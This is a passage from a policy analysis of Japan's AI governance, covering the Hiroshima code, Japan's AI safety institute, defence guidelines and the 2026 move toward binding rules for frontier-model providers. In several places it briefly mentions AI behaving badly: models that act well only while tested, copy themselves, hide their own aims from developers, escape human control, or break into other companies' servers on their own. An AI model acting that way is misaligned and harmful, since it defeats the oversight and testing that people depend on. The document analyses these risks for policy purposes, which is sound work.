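The reports may matter more if governments later use them as evidence. In CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka suggested that officials could use them in investigations of advanced models under the AI Promotion Act, and companies have since asked for Hiroshima reports to count under the amended law. A company would then be reporting to an authority that could check its claims against what it had done. Without such a law, a report's value depends on customers, journalists and researchers reading it. About half of the people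 Bogen and colleagues surveyed, all of whom worked on or with AI, knew of the scheme but not in detail.

### How Japanese is the text?

Japan led the negotiations, but most of the code's wording came from elsewhere. The eight promises to the White House match eight of the code's eleven actions one for one. Both texts call for companies to publish a system's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and both list models that copy themselves among the dangers to test for. American and EU officials had also announced plans for their own voluntary AI code shortly after the Hiroshima summit, so the idea of a voluntary code was not specifically Japanese either.

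The three actions without an American counterpart concern risk-management policies, technical standards, and the protection of data and intellectual property. The protection of intellectual property can hardly have come from Japanese law, since Article 30-4 gives AI developers unusually wide freedom to train on other people's work.

The Hiroshima texts take their general values from the OECD's 2019 AI principles. G7 leaders wrote that the texts build on those principles, and the texts' introduction refers to human rights, fairness, democracy and "human-centricity". The OECD principles apply to all AI and include little on how to test a particular model. The 2023 Hiroshima code covers the same values briefly and is mostly about what developers should do.

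Japanese officials helped to spread the term "human-centricity", which looks like the most Japanese word in the text, but Europeans used it too. G7 ministers discussed "human-centric" AI in Italy in 2017, Japan adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019, and the European Commission used the phrase in the title of a policy paper the following month.

The code's focus on humans also fits badly with the robot-culture explanation. Habuka argues that Europeans see AI strictly as a human tool, while the Japanese more readily accept a "horizontal relationship" between people and AI. He connects this with Japan's decision not to follow the EU in requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. Yet the code, which Japan did the most to produce, puts humans at the centre and does not mention machines as companions or equals. Japanese negotiators may have held such views and kept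 them out of a text that seven governments had to accept, but the code itself does not support the explanation.

Japan's influence is easier to see in the G7 leaders' statement that different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to applying the principles. Jurisdictions could therefore accept the text and keep their own systems, whether they preferred statutes, like the EU, or guidelines, like Japan.

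### Why Japan wanted interoperability

Officials call this aim interoperability. Countries keep different rules but make them compatible enough for a company to work under several at once, whereas under harmonisation they adopt the same rules.

Ichikawa, a Japanese policy scholar, explains Japan's aim in the Hiroshima AI Process in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*. Japan cannot set standards through market power, as the United States can, or through the reach of its regulation, as the EU can, but it can try to persuade both to accept a common core of standards, so that neither system shuts out Japanese companies or makes Japan's own rules unworkable. Japan is also the only Asian member of the G7, which may help it answer the complaint that Western countries write the world's rules.

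Ichikawa supports this by noting that the risk chapters in Japan's AI strategies begin with Japan's international contribution. He concludes that the government cared more about interoperability than about reducing the risks of AI at home. He similarly sees the ruling party's 2024 proposal for binding rules as an attempt to avoid criticism that Japan's laws were inadequate if advanced AI caused trouble around the world. The order of topics in a strategy is weak evidence of priorities, but the 2024 drafters' arguments fit his reading.

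Habuka explains the policy in more idealistic terms. In his view, the United States wants to export its values along with its technology, whereas Japan assumes that countries will continue to have different values. Japan's interests alone would have led it to the same position. It buys much of its AI from America and sells its products in Europe, so it has good reason to keep the American and European systems compatible.

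The diplomatic explanation accounts well for Japan's voluntary codes abroad. It explains why MIC kept returning to the subject from 2016, why the 2023 text contains so much from Washington and the OECD, and why Japan sought members outside the G7. Chance also helped, because the rotating G7 presidency came to Japan just after ChatGPT appeared. The diplomatic explanation explains less about domestic policy. Once its partners adopt statutes, a government that wants compatible rules has no reason to prefer guidelines, so the same aim could lead Japan towards binding rules.

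The aim has become harder to pursue since 2025. At the Paris AI summit that February, the American vice-president attacked European regulation and Britain declined to sign the declaration. Under Canada's presidency, the G7 used the Hiroshima texts for another purpose, producing a toolkit to help small firms adopt AI.

Frontier models put safety back on the agenda in 2026. G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the chair issued a statement on the security of frontier models that raised the option of setting up a high-level expert group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The next day, Japanese and South Korean officials discussed the Hiroshima process in Seoul and agreed to keep meeting (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席*).

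Takaichi, now prime minister, called for closer international cooperation on AI safety at a meeting in France in November 2026. She did not sign the meeting's closing document, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationalen Regeln aber nicht zu*. Her government was still seeking common rules for AI ten years after she proposed principles in Takamatsu.

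## Japan's view of AI safety and the move to binding rules

In 2016 Takaichi proposed eight AI principles to the G7, including that people should be able to control AI. But for most of the next ten years, Japanese officials used "AI safety" to mean that systems worked reliably, that people trusted them and that criminals could not easily misuse them. In 2026 officials began to worry about models that could carry out attacks or act in ways nobody intended, and they proposed binding rules for the companies that provide such models.

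### Safety as quality and reassurance

Japanese officials often pair the words *anzen* and *anshin*. *Anzen* is technical safety, meaning a low chance of harm, and *anshin* is the peace of mind of people who believe they are safe. The expert group used both words in the summary of its 2025 interim report, which called for a strategy under the heading "trustworthy AI" to make AI research and use safe and reassuring.

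A policy aimed at peace of mind concentrates on what already worries people, such as fake images, leaked data and unfair decisions. This focus suited officials who thought anxiety was keeping people from using AI, but it gives them less reason to look for dangers users would never notice, such as a model that behaves well only while being tested.

Japan's manufacturing tradition also shaped its view of AI safety. In 2020 the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public laboratory, published a guideline on managing the quality of machine learning. Under the guideline, a developer first decides how safe, accurate and fair the product has to be, and then checks that the training data cover the conditions in which it will be used. For example, the maker of a system that detects pedestrians would need enough pictures taken at night and in the rain. This method works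 well for a product with a single task but is much harder to apply to a general model, because nobody can list everything that people will ask it to do.

Politicians used the word "safety" more loosely. The Liberal Democratic Party's white paper of April 2024 had a chapter on ensuring safety that covered governance, disinformation and testing, as well as copyright, which few AI safety researchers abroad would consider part of their field.

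### Japan AISI

Prime Minister Kishida announced an AI safety institute in December 2023, a month after Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States had already announced their own institutes. Japan AISI opened on 14 February 2024 under Akiko Murakami, who had worked at IBM and the insurer Sompo Japan. The institute studies how to evaluate AI, writes standards and guidance, and cooperates with similar institutes abroad. Several ministries and public research laboratories take part in its work.

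One of its first projects was a comparison of Japan's business guidelines with the risk management framework that the American standards agency had published, so that a company following one could see how far it met the other. In September 2024 it issued a guide to evaluating AI safety and another on red-teaming. The evaluation guide has ten headings:

- harmful output
- misinformation and manipulation
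- fairness
- high-risk or unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

A tester following the guide might check whether a chatbot explains how to commit a crime or reveals someone's personal data. None of the guide's ten headings covers a model that deceives its testers or resists correction.

Japan AISI cannot require developers to submit models for testing, and it began with only a few dozen staff. In December 2025 the Liberal Democratic Party called on the government to strengthen it along the lines of Britain's AI safety institute. That institute also depends on developers' consent, but it hires many researchers of its own and tests leading companies' models before their release. TIMEWELL, a Japanese software company, reports that Japan AISI is to grow to about 200 staff, the size of the British institute.

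In the July 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office promised to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute and recruit technical experts. The institute would evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, collect information on incidents and share it in a crisis. The Cabinet Office also wanted a way to pass test results to the ministries that write the rules. But good testers are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than a Japanese public agency normally does.

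### Living with superintelligence

Some Japanese researchers thought about powerful AI well before the government did. In 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's main association of AI researchers, adopted ethical guidelines for its members. Under the last article, AI itself would have to follow the same guidelines to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". Yutaka Matsuo, who led the committee that drafted the guidelines, later chaired the expert group behind the 2025 interim report. That report deals with companies and users and does not include the idea of AI as a member of society.

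The most developed Japanese proposal is post-singularity symbiosis, which Hiroshi Yamakawa put forward in 2024. Yamakawa is an AI researcher who chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit organisation that promotes AI modelled on the brain. "Singularity" here means the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and humans can no longer direct events. His argument runs roughly as follows:

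1. Somebody will probably build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans.
2. Humans may fail to keep control of it, however hard they try.
3. After that, its decisions would largely determine what happens to humanity.
4. Researchers should therefore study now how people could survive and live well in such a world, alongside the work on keeping AI under control.

Yamakawa divides this study into three parts. Researchers would try to predict how a superintelligence would behave and what it would want. They would look for ways to influence its motives so that it would be benevolent towards humans. They would also work out how people might have to change, including which of their values they could keep. He treats this last question as open, because some human values may suit only a world that humans run.

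The weakest part of the proposal is the symbiosis, which depends on each side supplying something the other needs. A superintelligence might need nothing from humans. Its goodwill would then have to come from the work on its motives, which is close to the alignment problem that the proposal assumes researchers have failed to solve. Some people also worry that planning for life after loss of control makes losing it more acceptable. Yamakawa can reply that societies prepare for earthquakes without welcoming them, and that even a little preparation could matter a great deal if control does fail.

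Yamakawa's proposal draws on cultural ideas mostly in its vocabulary, although it sounds like the robot-culture explanation put into practice. *Kyōsei*, the Japanese word for symbiosis, also means living together in society. A Buddhist priest, Benkyō Shiio, led a movement under that name from the 1920s, and big companies adopted it as a slogan around 1990. The proposal's premises concern how capable AI might become and whether humans can control it, and people can accept them without believing in spirits. Western writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined machines succeeding humans decades earlier.

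The government has not adopted anything like it. One of the four policies in the July 2026 plan is to "Collaborate with AI", and the Cabinet Office describes a society in which humans and AI work together. This means AI does more of the work, while people remain accountable for decisions.

### Weapons

Japanese officials dealt with human control of AI more directly in weapons policy. In July 2024 the defence ministry published a basic policy on AI that named seven areas of use, including finding targets, analysing intelligence, command, and unmanned vehicles. The ministry's reasons were partly demographic. In fiscal 2023 the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, recruited only about half as many people as planned.

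In June 2025, days after the AI Promotion Act became law, the defence ministry issued guidelines for research and development of defence equipment that uses AI. Officials first sort each project by risk. A project is high-risk if the AI influences the weapon's use of destructive force, for example by identifying a missile's targets. High-risk projects go through two reviews. In the legal and policy review, officials check that the weapon could comply with international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They also check that it would not be a fully autonomous lethal weapon, one that can kill without human involvement. In the technical review, they ask whether responsibility stays with identifiable people, whether operators will understand the system, and whether it has been tested for errors and bias.

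These guidelines have no penalties, but contractors can hardly ignore them because the ministry decides which projects to fund. Their main weakness is that the ministry reviews its own projects. They also cover only how Japan develops weapons, while other rules govern the use of those weapons in battle.

Japan takes the same position abroad. In a May 2024 paper for the United Nations, the government said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons and that humans must remain involved in the use of force. It also argued that weapons with some autonomy can reduce human error and save labour. Japan voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, but it has preferred to negotiate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Countries there decide by consensus, which keeps the main military powers involved but lets any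 one of them block an agreement. In the July 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office promised "balanced discussions" that consider both humanitarian concerns and security.

### The turn of 2026

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) acted before the cabinet, publishing a new white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), on 19 May 2026. It has a section on moving from arguments over how strict regulation should be to designing trust. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026) reported that the party backed a "responsible" form of agile governance that combined soft and hard law. The politics had also become easier, because the party won a large majority in the lower house in February 2026. A fragmented Diet had been one reason for dropping binding rules in 2025.

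A month later the government released its draft of the second AI Basic Plan. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that officials had models such as Claude Mythos in mind when they wrote about the growing risk of cyberattacks. Older systems might help a criminal write a virus, but the Cabinet Office was now concerned about AI agents that could find a weakness in a computer system, plan and carry out an attack, and change their method when something failed. Such agents would let fewer people with less skill attack far more targets, and would leave defenders less time to react.

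The cabinet first responded with a defensive cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. Under it, the government warns operators of critical infrastructure and tests protective measures in finance before extending them to other fields. It also uses frontier models to search its own systems for weaknesses. The plan therefore depends on access to the same foreign models that had worried officials, which gives the government a reason not to drive their developers away.

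The cabinet promised to make more active use of inquiries under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act and to review the Act. In July, it did not commit to penalties.

### The working group

The review went to a seven-member working group under the government's expert panel on AI strategy. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. The other members were a computer scientist, the head of the AI company ABEJA, a representative of the business federation Keidanren, and Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura. Those last three had helped write the 2024 draft law for developers of frontier models, and had then sat on the bodies that set it aside.

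They first met on 28 October 2026. According to a summary of the minutes in 日本時事新聞, members thought that Article 16 worked in some respects and failed in others. The Article allows the state to analyse cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, so it was unclear whether officials could demand information about a danger that had not yet caused harm. One member said that some disclosure might now need hard law. Another noted that laws for particular industries cover businesses' use of AI but not the development and testing of models.

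Members were also wary of overregulation. They feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a law covered them, and that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese firms. They raised the problem of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes without knowing who made them.

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed hard law only for a few specified risks from AI systems above a certain level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else. Officials also wanted to regulate companies that provide AI before people who use it, since criminal law already covers much of what users might do.

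The group circulated its draft outline a week later, 21 days after its first meeting. The expert group that rejected binding rules had taken about seven months to produce its interim report.

### The November outline

The outline of 18 November had five elements: a duty to take safety measures, a duty to report, state powers to recommend and order changes, penalties, and a larger role for Japan AISI. According to 日本時事新聞, the duties apply to companies that offer high-performance AI as a service and whose models could play a central part in serious harm. The harm might come from cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, or AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes grave social disruption.

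A provider would go through these stages:

1. It takes safety measures against the specified risks. According to a Kyodo report carried by the Chinese site IT之家, its model must refuse to explain how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the company must prevent the model from breaking into other companies' servers by itself.
2. If serious harm occurs, the provider reports it. The government can also demand information when it thinks such harm is likely.
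3. If officials find the safety measures inadequate, they recommend improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, they can issue an order.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

A provider can also face a penalty for refusing to report. It would not face one merely for having poor safeguards, because the working group wanted only "indirect" penalties, for defying the state, and considered direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI inappropriate. The group was not entirely clear about what counts as defiance. In one passage it mentioned penalties for ignoring a recommendation, but Kyodo reported that they would come only after an order.

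Japan's privacy law already works in much the same way, with recommendations, orders and then fines. Lawmakers need not describe in advance every mistake an AI company might make. Officials can examine a particular model, decide what is wrong with it and tell the company in writing exactly what it must do. But they may not find a fault before it causes harm. If a badly protected model helped someone shut down a power grid in one night, its provider would not have disobeyed any order. Victims could sue, but the amended law would penalise the company only if it then failed to report or correct the fault. At the first meeting, members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where people's safety was at stake.

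The working group left the performance threshold undecided. Lawmakers in the EU and in US states such as California base theirs on the amount of computation used to train a model, set at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations respectively. Members objected, much as the strategy team had in 2024, that a fixed number would miss a growing number of capable models. Measuring what a model can do avoids this problem, but somebody has to run the tests, which is one reason to expand Japan AISI.

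The duties cover foreign companies if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent, which the group also left undefined. The group leaned against giving the same duties to a company that only builds another firm's regulated model into its own product. Because the duties fall on service providers, they would do little about a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer.

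The working group wrote that a single law covering every AI risk would be inappropriate. Guidelines and existing laws would continue to deal with copyright, privacy, hiring and most other matters.

### Why the government changed its mind

In January 2025, while officials were drafting the original bill, Jiji Press reported that the government would leave out penalties and improvement orders. The 2026 outline adds both.

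The working group gave three main reasons. Fears of serious harm from cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected behaviour by AI had grown since the start of 2026. The EU and California already imposed duties on developers. Finally, some companies had not cooperated with an inquiry that officials carried out under Article 16 of Japan's own Act.

The group did not name these companies or describe the inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were Japanese or foreign, or whether they refused or failed to answer. The finding still matters because the Act depends on companies volunteering information. In 2025 the expert group had reserved legislation for cases where companies would not act by themselves, and by that test the government now had a case for binding law.

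The lawyers behind the 2024 draft had already warned that foreign developers would answer first to the governments that could punish them. Jiji Press wrote that the bill apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Advances in the technology explain why the government acted in 2026, but the Act had been weak from the start.

### What the companies asked for

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. SB Intuitions is a SoftBank subsidiary that develops Japanese language models. 日本時事新聞 reported the requests of three of the six companies.

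| Question | Requests | November outline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom to cover | Anthropic: only developers of the most advanced models. Google: all businesses, whatever their size or country, including makers of open-weight models | Providers of high-performance AI that people use in Japan to a certain extent |
| What to report | Anthropic: serious incidents, and a risk report every six months. Google: mainly cases that actually caused serious damage in Japan | Serious harm, and whatever information the state demands |
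| Duties before release | Google: none | A duty to take safety measures, but no licence |
| Foreign services | SB Intuitions: the same rules wherever the company or its servers are | Covered |
| Trade secrets | SB Intuitions: limits on what companies must submit | Officials to consider how to protect them |
| Other countries' rules | Anthropic: one evaluation and one report that every country accepts | Consistency with foreign rules, and no duplicate procedures |

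Anthropic was the strongest supporter of regulation. It told the group that developers' voluntary efforts were insufficient and backed clear rules under government supervision. Google warned against a rigid approach and wanted any incident reports to fit the existing system for reporting cyberattacks.

Each request also suited the company that made it. A large American developer that already reports under Californian law could easily meet a similar Japanese duty, while SB Intuitions competes with foreign models and would be at a disadvantage if only domestic firms had to comply. The outline resembles many of the requests, but this does not prove that the companies wrote it, because members had raised foreign enforcement and clear definitions at the first meeting, before any company gave evidence.

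### Fines, prison and the state of the bill

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill based on this work. Faisal (2026) wrote in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that the bill provides for on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen for companies that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. He added that the government could publish the names of companies that ignore recommendations, and that false reports would also be penalized.

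These figures remain unconfirmed. The working group's outline of 18 November gave no amounts, and neither did Jiji Press or Kyodo in their reports on the draft bill. The figures are plausible because they match the privacy law's maximum penalties for disobeying an order of the privacy commission. If they are right, the largest fine would be about $628,000, less than California's maximum and a small fraction of the EU's. For a company the size of Google, a public order and the possible prosecution of an employee would be more serious than the fine.

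Enforcing rules abroad is harder, because Japanese inspectors cannot enter an office in San Francisco without American help. But Japan has some influence over foreign companies with many Japanese customers. In 2022 the government pressed dozens of foreign technology firms to register in Japan under the Companies Act, which allows fines for firms that fail to, and Google, Microsoft and Meta agreed. A developer with no staff or income in Japan would have less to lose by ignoring Japanese rules.

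In early December 2026 the proposal was still an outline, so its terms could change. The government planned to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet, probably in the ordinary session starting in January 2027.

### Loss of control

On 9 November, two days before the working group discussed the first draft, Prime Minister Takaichi joined an online session of a meeting on AI security hosted by the French government. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reported that she named loss of control, along with cyberattacks, as a new security challenge from the most advanced AI. In May 2024, government experts had given loss of control a single sentence. Takaichi also said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. According to the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, she told the meeting that Japan would review its AI law.

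Ziegler, who writes for a German-language news site about Japan, reported that Takaichi did not sign the closing document. Jiji Press did not mention a closing document, and no official Japanese explanation has confirmed or denied the report. Even if she did not sign, that would not mean she opposed binding rules, since her own officials were preparing them that week.

The Japanese idea of loss of control is still narrower than the one many AI safety researchers use. The working group wrote of AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption, and Kyodo's example was a model that breaks into another company's servers. Outsiders can observe such failures, and a company can be told to prevent them. Researchers also worry about a model that pursues its own aims and hides them from its developers. The outline could cover such a model if it caused harm, but a duty to report serious harm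 would not reveal one that was still behaving well. Finding it before it caused harm would require the kind of testing that Japan AISI has only begun to build up.

The government continued to promote AI while it prepared the bill. On 5 December, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that the government would review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to make AI easier to use.

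## Which explanation fits best?

No single explanation accounts for all four features of Japan's position, and robot culture, the most famous one, explains the least. Japan's worker shortage and weak AI industry best explain why the government promotes AI. Diplomacy explains the voluntary codes abroad and some of the timing of policy at home, while legal habit helps explain what kind of rules officials write.

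Each explanation depends on several premises, and its advocates tend to defend only the easy ones. Writing out all the premises shows which ones fail.

### The argument from robot culture

Habuka and Ichikawa both link Japan's policy to its robot culture, but they use the link to explain different things. Habuka cites friendly robots, old animist beliefs and an ageing population as reasons policymakers pushed AI adoption. He explains Japan's use of non-binding guidance by the speed and complexity of AI, without mentioning culture.

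Ichikawa makes the bolder claim that soft law exists mainly because Japan does not share the West's anxiety about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. He separates this anxiety from "real social risks" such as accidents and discrimination, which come with any new technology. Fear of AGI, he argues, leads societies to want rules before the danger appears. The full argument runs:

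1. Japanese stories, and perhaps older beliefs, present robots as friends.
2. People who grow up with these stories and beliefs fear future AI less.
3. Countries restrict AI in advance mainly where people fear future AI.
4. Japanese officials share the public's calm, or answer to it.

So Japan governs AI with light rules.

Japan has the robot stories that the cultural explanation relies on, though many are darker than it requires. In surveys, people in Japan worry less about AI than Americans do, but about as much as Germans. Nobody has shown that the stories cause the difference between Japan and the United States. The surveys compare whole countries, which also differ in wealth, news coverage and language. A better test would compare people within Japan who read a lot of robot comics with people who read none.

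The weakest step in the argument is the claim that fear of future AI leads to rules made in advance. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and aimed it at unsafe products and at unfair decisions in fields such as hiring, credit and policing. These are what Ichikawa calls real social risks. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later, during negotiations. Ichikawa also suggests that people in China may see AI much as the Japanese do, but China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since August 2023. If he is right about Chinese attitudes, calm about AGI does not lead to soft law.

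The public was not calm about AI either. In a survey of 4,000 people cited in the expert group's 2025 interim report, 66 per cent wanted the government to strengthen the law against criminal and other misuse of AI, the most common request. Officials gave loss of control a single sentence in 2024, perhaps because they were calm themselves, or perhaps because they thought fraud and fake images were more urgent.

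### The argument from legal culture

*Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) gives the fullest account of why guidance might be enough in Japan. Yoshinaga, a specialist in technology law at Keio University, writes that companies tend to comply because they know that ignoring a guideline could damage their reputation, lose them government support or bring stricter rules later, and that they fear losing public trust far more than a fine.

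Other writers describe the same habit in broader terms. Delvine Tan, in an essay written as a law student in Singapore, attributes soft law partly to a preference for consensus and gradual change. In the World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026), the author names harmony, trust and long-term relationships. The expert group's worry that law-abiding firms would be too cautious under new rules completes the argument:

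1. Japanese companies usually follow official guidance, because they value their reputation and their relations with ministries.
2. Guidance can therefore achieve in Japan what penalties achieve elsewhere.
3. Companies this careful would respond to binding rules by holding back useful research and services.

So a government that wants both safety and innovation should choose guidance.

Some evidence suggests that companies follow guidance. Yoshinaga notes that many technology firms were already following the three older guidelines that the ministries merged in 2024. But leading firms often sit on the commissions that write such guidelines, so they are the most likely to comply. Ichikawa thinks soft law mostly reduces accidental harm by large companies, since guidelines often don't reach smaller ones and criminals ignore them. Yoshinaga says foreign companies that ignore guidance could face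 restrictions on their operations, but the AI Promotion Act gave officials no power to impose them. In 2026 the government reported that some companies had not cooperated with its inquiry.

It is harder to tell whether guidance achieves what penalties would, because no authority measures compliance. Even the sympathetic author at the World Economic Forum warns that companies may interpret the principles to suit themselves or ignore them.

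The fear that rules will discourage careful companies confuses two reasons a company may hold back. A rule may carry a penalty, or the company may be unable to tell what the rule forbids. According to 日本時事新聞, members of the 2026 working group worried about companies holding back because the rules were unclear. A careful company might worry less about a clear duty with a penalty than about a vague principle without one.

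Japanese companies' willingness to follow guidance also doesn't fully explain why Japan avoids penalties. If these companies comply anyway, penalties are unnecessary for them but would also do them almost no harm. Their compliance is no reason to exempt other companies, including the foreign ones that supply most of the generative AI used in Japan.

The claim about consensus is also easy to overstate, because Japanese companies will go to court over an algorithm when enough money is at stake. Tan's essay describes a restaurant company that sued the review site Tabelog over an algorithm change that had lowered the company's ratings. A Tokyo court awarded damages in 2022, and a higher court reversed the decision in 2024.

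Ichikawa's paper also suggests that the government chose soft law because it lacked the staff for anything else. Few officials outside METI and MIC knew much about AI, and the Cabinet Office relied on staff borrowed from those ministries for short periods. Japanese civil servants normally stay for life, so the state hires few specialists in mid-career. A government short of specialists has good reason to prefer rules that need no inspectors. A staff shortage would also explain why, in 2026, officials planned to add penalties and expand Japan AISI at the same time.

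### The argument from labour and industry

Officials themselves make this argument most often. Yoshinaga points out that the first reason the ministries give for soft law, in their preface to the business guidelines, is that AI can help ease labour shortages. Tan adds an industrial motive, which is that wider use of AI would create demand for the advanced chips that Rapidus, a government-backed company, plans to make in Japan.

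1. Japan is short of workers and will be shorter.
2. AI and robots can do part of the missing work.
3. Japan is behind in building and using AI.
4. Binding rules would slow adoption and discourage developers.

So the government puts adoption first and keeps rules light.

Japan's labour shortage is real, but the amount of work that AI can replace is uncertain. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office cited a projection by the financial group Mizuho that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI would save 17.2 per cent of working time, equivalent to about 12 million workers. That is about 17.2 per cent of the 68 million people in work in Japan, so the saved hours would relieve the shortage to that extent only if they were as useful as new workers. Time that office workers save on reports, for example, cannot be used to lift care-home residents.

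Generative AI use is low in two of the fields with the worst shortages, at 8.9 per cent in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). Low use leaves room for growth, which supports the case for promotion. The figures also suggest that light rules did little to bring AI to the fields that need it most.

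Few people doubt that Japan is behind, but it is much less certain that binding rules would make things worse, at least for users. The interim report cites a survey of 620 people who were unsure about using generative AI or did not want to. The most common conditions they gave for using it, at 22 per cent each, were a proper way to monitor and audit it, a way to tell fact from falsehood, and rules on privacy and data leaks. People do not always do what they tell pollsters, but these answers don't support the idea that rules put users off.

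Developers spend money and time complying with rules. That is a good reason to exempt small companies, but a weaker reason to exempt a handful of very large ones, most of which already face duties in Europe and California.

This argument gives the government a strong reason to promote AI, but it supports light rules only if regulation would deter more users and developers than it would attract by making AI more trustworthy. Officials had evidence on both sides of that question. In 2024 the ruling party started from the same shortage and industrial weakness and concluded that a few binding rules would help adoption.

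### The argument from diplomacy

Ichikawa is also the main advocate of the diplomatic explanation, and he makes a better case for it than for robot culture. Adding Habuka's and Yoshinaga's points gives:

1. Japan cannot set world standards through its market, as the United States can, or through its regulation, as the EU can.
2. Its companies need both systems, so it wants them to be compatible.
3. Voluntary codes are the only detailed rules that Washington and Brussels will both accept.
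4. A country that promotes voluntary codes abroad will prefer them at home.

So Japan leads on voluntary codes and keeps its own law light.

The claims about Japan's weight and interests are sound. Yoshinaga supports the claim about voluntary codes by arguing that binding global rules are unlikely because countries differ too much in legal tradition and capacity. However, the Council of Europe produced a binding AI treaty in 2024. Countries as different as the United States and Britain signed it, but its duties are general and fall mainly on states.

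The inference from foreign to domestic policy fails, because the EU supported the Hiroshima code while finishing a law with large fines, and Canada and Britain supported it with no general AI law. Aiming for compatibility favors soft law in one year and hard law in another, depending on what Japan's partners do. The argument therefore explains changes in policy well, but it is also harder to refute.

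### Five countries

If the condition an explanation names is enough to produce light rules, other countries with that condition should also have light rules. The table compares Japan with four other countries. Its robot figures are for 2023 and come from the International Federation of Robotics.

| Country | People aged 65 or over | Factory robots per 10,000 workers | Well-known robot stories | AI law |
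| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 29% | 419 | Many, with robots as heroes, friends and weapons | Guidelines and a statute without penalties; a bill to add some |
| South Korea | About 20% | 1,012 | *Robot Taekwon V* (1976), and Japanese series on television | A binding general statute with small fines |
| Singapore | About 18% of residents | 770 | Few of its own | Guidelines and voluntary testing tools |
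| United Kingdom | About 19% | Below the world average of 162 | The Cybermen of *Doctor Who*; the friendly giant of *The Iron Man* | Existing laws, applied by each sector's regulator |
| Germany | About 23% | 429 | The false Maria in *Metropolis* (1927) | The EU's AI law, with large fines |

Neither Singapore nor Britain had a general AI statute at the start of 2026. In 2024 the British government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

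South Korea is the hardest case for most of the explanations. Its fertility rate is lower than Japan's, at about 0.75 children per woman in 2024, so it will age faster. Its factories use more robots per worker than any other country's. Its people worry less about AI than the Japanese do, and a generation of them grew up with Astro Boy on television. Its ministries have a long tradition of administrative guidance. South Korea nevertheless has a binding AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed almost unanimously in December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026.

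Under the Act, companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI, and label realistic fakes. Those that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as medicine, hiring and lending, must manage its risks and keep a person in charge. Developers of the largest models have safety duties, and large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. The science ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. Fines go up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, but the ministry promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

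The labour explanation was supposed to explain why Japan had no binding rules, but South Korea has them across far more uses of AI than Japan proposed to cover in 2026. South Korea's law is still light. Most of the Act promotes AI, with support for data centres, training and small companies, and its fines are too small to matter much to a large firm. This shows that South Korea's demography did affect its policy. The maximum fine in Japan's bill, reportedly 100 million yen, would be about 30 times as large as South Korea's but would apply to far fewer companies.

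The Korean vote also weakens Habuka's argument that Japan retreated in 2025 partly because a fragmented Diet made it difficult to pass major laws. The National Assembly passed its Act twelve days after impeaching the president, so a divided parliament can pass an AI law if the parties agree on it.

Singapore poses the opposite problem for the robot-culture explanation, because it chose guidelines without anything like Japan's stock of robot stories. Britain also chose guidelines, although its most famous fictional robots are mostly villains. Tan groups Japan with these two countries because all three were applying existing laws to generative AI. So a country can prefer soft law without a tradition of friendly robots. Singapore is also a problem for the legal-culture explanation, because its government is known for strict fines and can't be said to avoid penalties out of a preference for harmony.

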